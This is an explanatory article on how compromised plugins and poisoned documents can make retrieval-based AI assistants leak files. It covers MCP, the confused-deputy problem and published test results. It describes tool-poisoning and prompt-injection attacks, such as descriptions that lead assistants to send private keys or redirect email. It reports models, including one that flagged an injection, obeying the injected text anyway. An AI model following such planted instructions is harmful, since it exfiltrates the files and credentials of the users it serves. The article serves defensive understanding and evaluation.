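# Compromised plugins and file leaks in AI assistants that retrieve documents

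## How an assistant uses plugins to find and read documents

An AI assistant is a language model together with the software that gives it documents and tools and carries out its requests. Companies use assistants to answer questions from their own files. For example, when an employee asks what a supplier agreed to, the software finds relevant passages in the document store and places them in the model's input, a process called retrieval. The model then writes an answer from those passages.

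The assistant does most of its searching and acting through plugins, which are components that supply data or carry out actions. One plugin searches documents, another sends mail, and a third converts currencies. Vendors also call them connectors, tool servers or extensions. The company's own programmers write some of them and outside parties write many of the rest, but the same model uses them all at the same time. Because they share a model, an attacker who controls one plugin can sometimes use it to make the assistant fetch files that the plugin isn't allowed to see and hand them over.

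A hypothetical company has 50,000 files, and one of its engineers may open 8,000 of them. A project folder holds 200 files, and the engineer needs only 10 for today's task of checking a supplier's pipe diameters against the company's specification. The assistant has three plugins: document search, mail, and a third-party unit converter. The search plugin works with the engineer's access rights, so it can reach 800 times as many files as the task requires. The mail plugin sends messages as the engineer. The converter runs on its vendor's server and turns inches into millimetres. It holds no company credential and needs no access to files.

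### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) studied 268 of them, using the versions in OpenAI's store that June. Each plugin came with a manifest, a short file containing two descriptions of what the plugin did, one for the user and one for the model. Once a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT added the second description to the model's input. The travel site Kayak used the same sentence for both descriptions, but the format allowed them to differ. The researchers thought OpenAI's review process was weak and argued that nobody should implicitly trust plugins from arbitrary third parties.

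In June 2023 OpenAI offered developers function calling, a general version of the plugin mechanism. Simon Willison (2023) explained in *OpenAI*, a note on the announcement, that the developer sends the model function definitions, the model returns a structured request for one of the functions, and the developer's code runs it and passes back the result. ChatGPT's plugins later became "Actions", which have a similar structure.

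The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting assistants to plugins. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits.

As of December 2026, the current revision of the Model Context Protocol is its fifth release, dated 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, schedules the next for 30 March 2027, replacing an earlier December target. Much of what Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists for July concerns transport and login. The protocol no longer uses sessions, each request is self-contained, and clients must check more carefully which login service they are dealing with. The client still collects descriptions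 from plugins and gives them to the model. A client and a plugin can settle on an older revision that both support, so assessing a real deployment also requires knowing which revision it uses.

In MCP, a plugin is called a "server", and the application that runs the model is a "host" containing one "client" component for each server. For security purposes, the host and its components are best treated as a single client, the application that runs the model, connects to plugins and decides which requests to carry out. Plugins can run locally on the user's own computer or remotely on somebody else's.

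### One request, from question to answer

Before the engineer types anything, the client asks each plugin for a list of its tools. The plugin returns each tool's name, a description and a formal schema of its arguments. The client then merges the lists into one registry for the model, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) overview explains. The plugins' developers wrote all of this text. They can also label a tool, for instance as read-only, but a Model Context Protocol (2026) post describes these labels as hints, which clients must distrust by default.

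Connecting may require a login. The engineer then approves the access in a browser, and the client receives an access token, a credential that lets its holder use a service with stated permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) limits each token to one plugin and forbids plugins from accepting or passing on tokens meant for anything else. Local plugins instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings and keys already on the machine. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the unit converter asks for none. Practice is looser than the text suggests, and the roadmap's maintainers acknowledge that existing plugins rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens.

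The tool definitions then become part of the model's input. According to *Define tools*, Anthropic's interface builds one system prompt, the block of text that carries standing instructions, from the tool definitions, their configuration and any system prompt the developer supplied. OpenAI also inserts function definitions into the system message. So a sentence written by the converter's vendor appears beside the company's own rules for the assistant, and the engineer's question comes after them.

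The model now produces a tool call, a structured request that names the search tool and gives it a query. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The client intercepts the call and sends it to the plugin it belongs to. Before the call is sent, software or a person can refuse it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that clients show the arguments before sending them, since arguments can carry data out. The specification uses "should" for both measures, so neither is strictly required.

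The search plugin receives the query along with the client's token. That token gives access to the plugin, but the plugin is not allowed to forward it to the document store, so it needs a second credential. In the invented company, the second credential carries the engineer's rights and therefore opens only the 8,000 files the engineer may read. If the company had given the plugin a single account for all staff, that account might open all 50,000 files, and the plugin's own code would have to check which files each person may see.

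The plugin looks for passages that match the query and returns the best ones, so the model reads text written by whoever wrote the files. This text can make up a good part of what the model reads. In an example from Microsoft (2023), a chat app for conference attendees retrieved six matches for one question about a talk. The request came to 1,967 tokens (the word fragments that models read), nearly half of the 4,096 the model could handle at the time. Newer models can handle far more.

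The client adds the passages to the conversation, then sends the tool definitions, question, tool call and result back to the model. The model can answer or call another tool. If the supplier's diameters are in inches, for example, it can call the converter, which receives a number and returns a number, along with any other text the vendor's server includes. The client adds that output to the conversation too, and the loop continues until the model stops requesting tools and writes its answer. If the engineer wants the answer mailed to a colleague, the model also calls the mail plugin, which acts in the engineer's name.

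### One input, many authors

By the end of this short exchange the model's input holds text from at least five sources.

| Text in the input | Who wrote it | Credential used to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company | None |
| Tool names and descriptions | The developers of the three plugins | The engineer's tokens for search and mail; none for the converter |
| The question | The engineer | The engineer's login to the assistant |
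| Passages from files | Colleagues, suppliers, anyone whose document is in the store | The search plugin's credential, with the engineer's rights |
| The converted figure | The converter vendor's server | None |

One design principle of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The converter, for example, receives only a number. This principle limits what a plugin receives, but the plugin's own text still reaches a model that can use every other plugin's tools.

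A language model reads instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, so it can confuse the two. A conventional database program can avoid this by putting the command in one slot and the customer's name in another, so that nothing in the name can become a command. In a language model's input, markers show which parts came from the user and which from a tool. Developers train models to give those parts different weight, but this learned tendency can fail. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes such training, along with labelling data and detecting attacks, as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two".

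Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The security firm Invariant Labs, in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), calls it tool poisoning when that text is in a plugin's description of its tools. The firm noted that the model gets the complete description while users typically see a simplified version. Willison has written that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". How often a given model follows such text has to be measured, but nothing in the structure of the input prevents it.

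Tool descriptions are especially hard to defend because honest ones are instructions too. Anthropic advises developers to write at least three or four sentences on each tool, covering when the model should use it, when it shouldn't, and what each argument means. A model that ignored all direction from plugins could hardly use them, so a filter can't simply remove everything that reads like an order. It has to distinguish a legitimate instruction to give a unit converter a number and a unit from an instruction to give it something it doesn't need, which requires some understanding of what the tool is for.

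### Whose plugin, whose text

Hostile text can reach the model through a plugin in three situations, and the checks that help are different in each.

In the simplest case, the plugin is malicious from the start. For example, someone publishes a unit converter to steal data, and it may still convert units correctly. A careful review before installation might catch this, at least if the malicious part is already visible.

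A plugin may also be harmless when the company admits it, but change later because an attacker takes over its server, its owner sells it, or an update adds something new. Invariant Labs warned that a plugin can change its description after the user has approved it, and compared this to public package indexes, where a package can turn harmful after people have come to rely on it. MCP allows tool lists to change, for good reasons. According to the overview, a client that is notified of a change immediately refreshes its registry and updates the tools available to the model. The overview doesn't mention asking the user to approve the change. OpenAI's stated policy in 2023 was stricter. It said it would remove plugins that changed, though Iqbal and colleagues doubted that it fully enforced its rules. A remote plugin can also change while its description stays the same, and the model can't inspect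 the new code because it receives only the tool's definition and results.

In both of these cases the plugin is compromised, meaning that an attacker controls how it behaves. In the remaining case, the plugin works properly but delivers a document that somebody else has filled with hostile text. The Record, reporting on the NCSC's guidance, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that an automated system will screen. In the invented company, the document could be one of the supplier's files in the project folder. Vetting the search plugin would not prevent this, because the attacker needs only a way to get a file into the store. Both kinds of attack exploit the same weakness in the model. If a model follows a planted instruction in a file, there is some reason to expect that it would also follow one in a converter's reply. Experiments with hostile documents are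 therefore relevant evidence about compromised plugins, though they don't replace testing compromised plugins directly.

Some compromised plugins steal files with their own code rather than through the model, a distinction that people who discuss "malicious MCP servers" often blur. A local plugin is a program on the user's machine, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that it may have direct access to the user's system. If the converter were such a program, it could open the engineer's files itself, without involving the model. A compromised search plugin could similarly use the credential it already holds to read 8,000 files. These are long-standing software security problems with established remedies, such as running the program in a sandbox and giving it a narrower credential. Training the model to resist injection doesn't address them, and the client's record of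 tool calls may not show the theft.

The remote converter is in a much weaker position. It has no files or token, and its own code can work only with what the client sends it. To obtain a contract from the document store, it must get the model to request the contract through the search plugin and then include the contents in a later call that leaves the company. The client must also carry out both calls. It could in principle refuse either one, but both carry the engineer's authority, and the client has no built-in way to tell that they originated with the converter. The computer security term for a program in the client's position is "confused deputy".

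## The confused deputy: how a plugin without file access can obtain files

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident in the late 1970s, in which a program destroyed a company's billing records while running exactly as written. Norm Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and said he had changed inessential details. The customer who caused the damage was in much the same position as the unit converter in the invented company.

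### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare sold customers time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write optional debugging output to.

Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so the compiler recorded statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The billing information, (SYSX)BILL, was in the same directory.

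A customer learned the name (SYSX)BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing information.

Hardy couldn't find a line of code to blame. The output code was meant to write to whatever file the customer named, and customers had good reasons to name files in other directories. The programmers could not have told it to reject names in SYSX, because that name did not exist when they wrote the code. Somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might also want output there. A check for (SYSX)BILL alone would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the code had been correct until Tymshare granted the licence. To foresee the problem, somebody would have had to examine every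 situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources. The licence covered SYSX, and the customer's permissions, which came with the command to run the compiler, covered the customer's files. Hardy wrote that the compiler "has no way to keep them apart". It should have used the licence only for statistics and the customer's permissions only for debugging output, but its request to open a file contained only a name and didn't indicate which authority it was relying on.

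Tymshare first tried to fix this by adding a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open (SYSX)BILL under the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. This fixed the compiler, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. The programmers saw no obvious way to generalise the repair. The rules for opening a file were already unwieldy, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

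### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Somebody running an errand there has no way to open only the doors that the sender could open. Unix file permissions work like this. A program names a file, and the request succeeds or fails without the program choosing a credential to present.

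Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. The customer has no capability for the billing file and so could not pass one, and the compiler would never have to work out whose permission applies. A Unix file descriptor, a handle to an open file that one program can pass to another, is close to a capability.

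Hardy's company, Key Logic, built the KeyKOS operating system on this principle. Its engineers had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage, but their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a program that holds several keys and tries each one until one works can still become a confused deputy. To avoid this, the program has to keep track of what each key is for, which requires knowing the context in which it received the key. A compiler with two output files can do this easily, but it is much harder for an assistant that takes requests in ordinary English.

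### The converter in the customer's place

The parts of Hardy's story correspond to parts of the invented company as follows.

| | Tymshare | The invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Program that can reach the file | The compiler | The assistant, whose client carries out the model's tool calls |
| Authority it uses | The home files licence | The engineer's credential |
| Party that can't reach the file | The customer | Whoever controls the converter |
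| How that party points to the file | A file name | Text in a tool description or result |
| Harm | Debugging output overwrites the bills | A contract leaves the company |

A query for the contract, like the compiler's request to open a file, doesn't show who prompted it. The model writes only the query, and the surrounding software supplies the credentials, so the authority is ambient from the model's side.

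Hardy's remark about the licence applies here too. Suppose the company had installed the converter first and the search plugin a month later. The converter would have become dangerous when the assistant gained access to files, even though nobody had changed it and an earlier review of it might have been sound at the time.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the "two masters" to coding assistants, where one master is the person who installed the assistant and the other is whichever document or tool description it last retrieved. This describes the sources of instructions well but the sources of authority less well, because Hardy's customer brought some permissions to the compiler and the converter brings none. In the invented example, all the authority comes from the engineer and the company. A "switch hats" call would therefore have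 no second set of permissions to switch to unless somebody first wrote down what requests from the converter may do.

The compiler did its damage in a single step, but a leak through the assistant takes two tool calls, and the attacker has nothing after the first.

### Reading a file and receiving it

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for a confused deputy. They write R for the set of permitted pairs, so (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access or influence b. When an agent, their word for an assistant that acts through tools, accesses a target for a logged-in user, it is a confused deputy if

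(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee doesn't have permission to open the personnel database, but the agent does, because it performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the employee receives data they could not have obtained by querying the database directly.

The two memberships describe only who has access to what. The definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) also requires that the deputy use its privilege as a consequence of the user's request. Without this requirement, an agent that reads the salary database to run the monthly payroll would count as a confused deputy with respect to almost every employee.

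The invented company would have the salaries problem if its search plugin used a single account for all staff. A simple fix is to check the engineer's own permissions before returning anything.

With the converter in the user's place, the condition becomes

(converter, contract) ∉ R and (agent, contract) ∈ R.

The confused deputy description still applies, but checking the engineer's permissions no longer prevents the leak. The check finds that (engineer, contract) ∈ R, because the contract is one of the 8,000 files the engineer may read. It correctly confirms the engineer's access and allows the request, but it doesn't test whether the contents will go to somebody else.

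The definition by Siu and colleagues doesn't strictly cover this case, because it requires a logged-in user. Under their framework, it would be indirect prompt injection, in which text from an unauthenticated source leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. Passing on the contract would also breach what they call data isolation, which requires (source, destination) ∈ R for everything in a tool call's arguments. However, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, count prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent follows untrusted content using the human's authority. Under either label, checking the engineer's permissions doesn't stop the attack.

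A company therefore has to decide whether the assistant may read a given file for the current task, and whether a given recipient may have its contents. For the engineer's pipe check, the permission check reduces the number of reachable files from 50,000 to 8,000. Checking each file against the task would reduce it to 10. Checking the recipient would reduce it to zero for the converter, which needs no files.

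Whether a task requires a document and whether a given recipient may see it are separate questions. The pipe check may need both the supplier's data sheet and the company's internal specification, but the supplier should perhaps receive only the data sheet. A published price list could go to anybody, although the assistant has no reason to open it for this task. Surapani and colleagues separate the two questions by drawing one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of where content came from and where it may flow. Tools appear in both graphs because an agent needs permission to use them and shouldn't trust the text they return. According to *DelegateGuard* (2026), the OMNI-LEAK study of systems with several agents found leakage even with access control in place, which is evidence that access control isn't enough by itself.

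The question about recipients is hard to answer for whole files. The converter isn't allowed to have the contract, but it needs a pipe diameter that may well come from the contract. A rule covering the whole contract would therefore either prevent the conversion or allow the leak. The formula can handle this if somebody treats the diameter as a separate source, much as Siu and colleagues do with a user's grocery budget in one of their examples. This means deciding in advance which pieces of which documents each plugin needs.

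Asking whether an action serves the task may also miss some violations. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that finds an instruction in an online recipe to use a particular one of the user's payment methods. They call this a violation even though paying for ingredients serves the task, because only the user should choose the payment method. Under their combined formula, however, an outside instruction is acceptable whenever the resulting action serves the task, so the payment would be allowed. The stricter view seems safer for document search, because a file may be relevant to the pipe check even when the converter's text should not determine whether the assistant retrieves it.

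### A model can also mistake what the user wants

Hardy's customer clearly asked for the debugging output to be written to (SYSX)BILL. The only ambiguity was whose authority the compiler should use. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, describe a different ambiguity in language-model agents. They write that the traditional doubt is about which principal (a party the deputy can act for) the deputy serves, whereas with an agent the doubt is about what the principal intended.

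An assistant can leak a file even when there is no attacker. Suppose the engineer types "check the diameters against our spec and let the supplier know". The engineer hasn't said whether the supplier should get a yes or no, a list of differences or the specification itself. An assistant that attaches the specification is using the engineer's authority on the engineer's behalf, but it may still leak a confidential document, and keeping track of whose authority is in use wouldn't prevent that.

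Lan and colleagues' contrast does not fully hold when a plugin is compromised, because both ambiguities are present at once. The model has to infer what the engineer wants from an input that also contains the converter's text, so an attacker can influence that inference as well as add a competing request.

Accounts differ on where the weakness lies. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's NCSC, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". It argues that developers can fix a traditional confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and the damage. In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list thread among capability researchers, Mark Miller replied to Karp (2026) that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". Hardy's compiler example supports Miller's view, since it involved no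 misunderstanding.

The two views are compatible if the model and the client are considered separately. David C is describing the model, which can be misled. The client is ordinary software that can refuse a tool call regardless of why the model produced it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating the model as untrusted and examining how the surrounding software handles a bad call. David C's article also recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model.

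How much the client can achieve depends on whether anybody can write the rule in advance. This is easy for the converter, which needs only a number and a unit. It is much harder for mail, because the engineer might legitimately send almost any of the 8,000 files to a colleague, and the client can't tell from the message alone whether the engineer wanted it sent.

### How far capabilities help when the model chooses

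If the company gave the assistant capabilities for the 10 files in today's task instead of a credential for 8,000, a compromised converter could obtain at most those 10. This is a large improvement, and it doesn't depend on the model resisting manipulation. But the assistant would still hold both the file capabilities and a capability to send mail, and the model would still decide how to combine them. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) argues that capabilities address the traditional confused deputy, which handles a single request, but that a program that works in many steps may hold several unrelated authorities at once.

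In the mailing-list thread, Karp asked whether there was a proof that a capability system can't contain a confused deputy. William ML Leslie answered that one can easily build such a deputy by putting its capabilities in a lookup table and letting whoever makes the request choose one. Tool calling looks very much like this, with the model choosing from the software's table of tools.

Mellafe Zuvic found this design in the public code of two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex. Both look up the tool the model named and run it with the model's arguments. By default, neither framework checked whether the values in a call were allowed, and neither did the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The "capability gates" in the paper's title are lists of the tools a model may use, a looser sense of "capability" than Hardy's. Such a list can keep the model from using the mail plugin at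 all, but if the plugin is on the list, the list does not separate proper messages from improper ones.

Miller replied to Karp that a deputy is safe if it identifies resources only by capabilities, but added that this is a severe restriction, which many normal programs don't meet. An assistant falls far short of it. The engineer asks for "the supplier's diameters", and something has to turn those words into a reference to a file. If the model does that after reading the converter's text, that text can affect which file it picks.

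Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. They designed a small programming language in which parts of a program run with different authority and an adversary writes one of the parts. They define a program as safe if, for each location the adversary wants to overwrite, either the adversary can't affect what ends up there or the adversary could have written the same thing there directly.

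Capabilities stop Hardy's case, in which the adversary supplies the reference to the protected location, but not cases in which the deputy already holds the capability and the adversary influences how it is used. In one example, the adversary doesn't hold the capability but controls a true-or-false value that determines whether the deputy writes 41 or 42 to a protected location. Rajani and colleagues also worked out restrictions under which capabilities would be sufficient, and concluded that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

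An assistant is in that deputy's position whenever it has search and mail tools and reads text by several authors. The proof concerns overwriting, and the researchers did not address rules about reading, so it applies to leaks only by analogy. In both cases, though, an outsider influences a choice that the deputy makes with authority it already has.

Provenance tracking did work in the small language. The system labels each value with the parties that influenced it, and refuses to write the value to a protected location if any of those parties is untrusted. When the labels also covered indirect influence, such as the choice between 41 and 42, this prevented every attack except those using influence that the programmer had deliberately allowed. Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, builds a more general rule on the same idea. An action may use only the authority of the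 request that caused it or, if it has several causes, only the authority that all of them share. Anything more requires an explicit, authorised step. Gallo's guarantee holds only if the system's record of causes is complete.

Such a record is hard to keep with a language model, because everything in its input can affect everything it writes. Siu and colleagues assume an ideal function that identifies which inputs acted as instructions, and accept that real systems may only approximate it. The cautious alternative is to count every author in the input as a cause, which limits the assistant to the authority they all share. In the invented company, the engineer's request has authority over 8,000 files and the converter's text has authority over none, so an assistant with the converter's description in its input could not search any files. The company would have to authorise exceptions or keep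 the converter's text away from the model that does the searching, and its security would depend on how well it did so.

There are simpler versions of the rule. David C reports one, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits an agent to the authority shared by everyone in the chain of delegation. This limit would block the request for salaries, because the employee is in the chain. It might not block the converter, which isn't in the chain because nobody delegated anything on its behalf.

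### The narrower meaning in MCP's guidance

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance uses "confused deputy" for a specific fault in sign-in consent. Some plugins are proxies that connect clients to another company's service. A proxy may use the same identity with that service's login system for every client. After the user approves that identity once, the browser may keep a cookie that lets later requests skip the consent page. An attacker who registers a client with the proxy can then use the earlier approval to access the service as the user, without the user's consent.

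This is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because the proxy uses the user's approval of one client to serve another client. To prevent this, the guidance requires the proxy to get the user's consent for each client separately before forwarding the user to the other service's login. The guidance also links the term to the kind of token forwarding that MCP forbids.

These rules protect the sign-in process and the tokens it issues. They don't apply to the converter, which needs no sign-in. In the invented company, every token could be issued and used correctly, and the contract could still be sent out through a tool call. So when a vendor says its product prevents confused deputy attacks, a reviewer should ask whether that covers only sign-in or also what the assistant does with files it is allowed to read.

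## What controlled tests show about assistants obeying hostile plugins

Whoever controls the converter receives a contract only if the model follows the instructions in the converter's text and the client carries out the resulting tool calls. Researchers showed in 2023 that this kind of leak was possible, and since 2025 they have measured how often models comply. The rates range from zero to 100%, depending on the model and the test setup.

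### Demonstrations from 2023 and 2024

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes a 2023 test in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to leak a user's email. The attacker controlled only a web page. The user had switched on a plugin for opening web pages and another, from the automation company Zapier, that could read the user's mail. After ChatGPT opened the attacker's page, it fetched the latest email through Zapier's plugin and sent out a summary through the browsing plugin. Both plugins worked as their makers intended, so vetting them would not have prevented the leak.

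Zapier responded by requiring an authenticated confirmation from the user. An ordinary confirmation link would have been too weak because ChatGPT might have opened the link itself. Rehberger also wanted the platform to stop one plugin from triggering another by default. OpenAI has since replaced these plugins with Actions. One successful attack on a 2023 model doesn't establish how often such attacks would succeed against any current model.

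In the same year, Iqbal and colleagues examined how many plugins in OpenAI's store could cause harm. They read the plugins' files and tried out the suspicious ones in ChatGPT, but mounted no attacks. By their count, 35 plugins had features that could harvest user data, 27 had features that could help someone hijack a user's account, and six could take over the ChatGPT session. One plugin, which helped people write product listings for Amazon, had a harmless instruction in its description telling ChatGPT always to reply in English. ChatGPT then did so for the whole session, even when the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin.

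OpenAI told the researchers that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers disagreed, and they learned that at least one plugin maker had reported, without result, a problem that only OpenAI could fix. The store they studied no longer exists, so their counts are out of date, but the mechanism persists in MCP clients, which also give the model descriptions written by plugin developers.

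*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a document assistant that many businesses were already using. The attacker was an employee who shared a false sales report with colleagues, so the study is about hostile documents rather than hostile plugins. The false report alone did little damage, because Copilot presented its figures next to the genuine ones and linked to both reports. When the false report also contained text addressed to the assistant, Copilot used only the false figures, and in one variant it left out the link to its source.

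Most of these results concern wrong answers, but one concerns confidentiality. Copilot searched a stored index of the files that it refreshed only periodically, so it could still answer from a document for about 164 seconds after the researchers deleted it, or about 183 seconds if they removed only the relevant passage. Somebody who shares a confidential file by mistake may therefore expose its contents even if they withdraw it a moment later.

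Microsoft's defences against hostile text include "spotlighting", which isolates untrusted input, and Prompt Shields, a detection tool, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which applies information-flow rules that loosely resemble the provenance tracking Rajani and colleagues proved effective in their small language. None of these measures is aimed at the indexing delay.

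### Poisoned tool descriptions

In an April 2025 test, Invariant Labs connected the coding assistant Cursor to a hostile plugin whose only advertised function was to add two numbers. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor read private keys for logging in to other machines and a settings file that typically holds credentials for other plugins. It passed all of this to the plugin along with the numbers. Cursor did ask the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the call's full contents, so the user could not see the keys.

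Invariant Labs then added a trusted mail plugin. Cursor sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack worked without the model calling the malicious plugin, so the user saw only the trusted one in use. These were demonstrations, and the firm did not report how often they failed.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, a benchmark for tool poisoning. With help from language models, they wrote 1,348 test cases based on 45 real MCP plugins with 353 tools. Each case paired an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool description, placed in the model's input beside the genuine tools. An attack counted as successful if the model requested a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted. The researchers did not measure what would have happened if a client had carried out the request.

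Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off had the lowest, 5.1%. Attacks that changed a detail of something the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for two versions of an attack that added an action the user had not requested. A check that looks only at which tool the model is calling would miss a changed detail, because the tool is still the one the user's request called for.

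Models rarely refused. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried on with the user's request. In 18.9% of the failures, however, it tried to call the poisoned tool itself. The researchers scored these attacks as failures because they were no longer stealthy, though a company would probably not consider them failures.

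Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older test of hostile tool results, and placed them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these succeeded only 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. So although hostile documents and hostile descriptions exploit the same weakness, a good score against one is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

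### Leaks behind a harmless answer

In the *Silent Egress* experiments of February 2026, Lan and colleagues asked an assistant 480 times to summarize a web page that contained hostile text. The assistant ran on Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. In 423 runs, or 88%, it sent a request to the researchers' collection server. It never contacted the server in 120 control runs with ordinary pages. Users mostly judge an assistant by its answers, and in 95% of the successful attacks the answer looked harmless.

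The researchers deliberately made the attack easy. They put the secret directly in the model's input, whereas the converter would first have to get the model to fetch it. The standing instructions covered little more than how to call tools. The 88% is therefore weak evidence of how a commercial assistant would behave in late 2026. The finding about harmless answers probably carries over better, since the answer and the tool call are separate outputs and nothing forces the model to mention the call in its answer.

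Lan and colleagues also compared defences, with 30 runs for each. Firmer standing instructions cut the leak rate from 100% to 67%. Marking the web text as untrusted made no difference by itself. A list of permitted web destinations, enforced by the software, cut leaks to zero. The model still tried to send the data in every run, but the client did not carry out its requests.

### Eighteen models with a hostile plugin

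The broadest evidence on newer models comes from *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), by Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace. In July 2026 they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 set-ups: 11 frameworks (code libraries developers use to build clients) and OpenAI's interface without a framework. This made 9,720 combinations.

Each client connected to an honest plugin, which could read files and make web requests, and to a malicious one. The researchers planted a secret in a shared folder and set up a server to record anything sent to the attacker's address. The attacker could write the malicious plugin's descriptions and results, but could not change the user's question, the standing instructions or the model.

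The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. That figure covers several outcomes of very different severity:

| What happened | Combinations | Share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's server | 255 | 2.8% |
| The assistant contacted the server, but without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The assistant took another action the attacker wanted, and nothing reached the server | 1,371 | 14.9% |

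Most of the last group were calls to the malicious plugin's own tools, which only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained. But the researchers counted a call if it included either the secret or just the attacker's address, so not all of these calls were leaks. The share of combinations in which a real attacker would have obtained the secret is therefore at least 2.8% and at most 17.6%, which is the sum of the table's first and last rows.

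The choice of model mattered most. Claude Fable 5 failed in 2 of 465 combinations (0.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 of 530 (1.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 44 of 354 (12.4%). Amazon's Nova Pro failed in almost half, 245 of 493. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway, so a warning in a model's output doesn't guarantee that the model won't follow the injected instructions.

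The frameworks gave little protection. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hostile text. Two had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not let two tools share a name, which blocked the scenarios that copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. The worst result, 34.4%, came from smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code.

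Results varied around these averages. The rate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick differed by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups. In August 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported tests by ASSET Research Group in which the same model refused in one coding client and complied in another. However, *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a study, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in results.

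These findings conflict less than they seem to. When none of the clients being compared tries to stop an attack, the choice of client will make little difference. Such a comparison can't show how much a client could prevent if it tried, and the list of permitted destinations in the *Silent Egress* experiments suggests that a client could prevent a lot.

### What training has achieved

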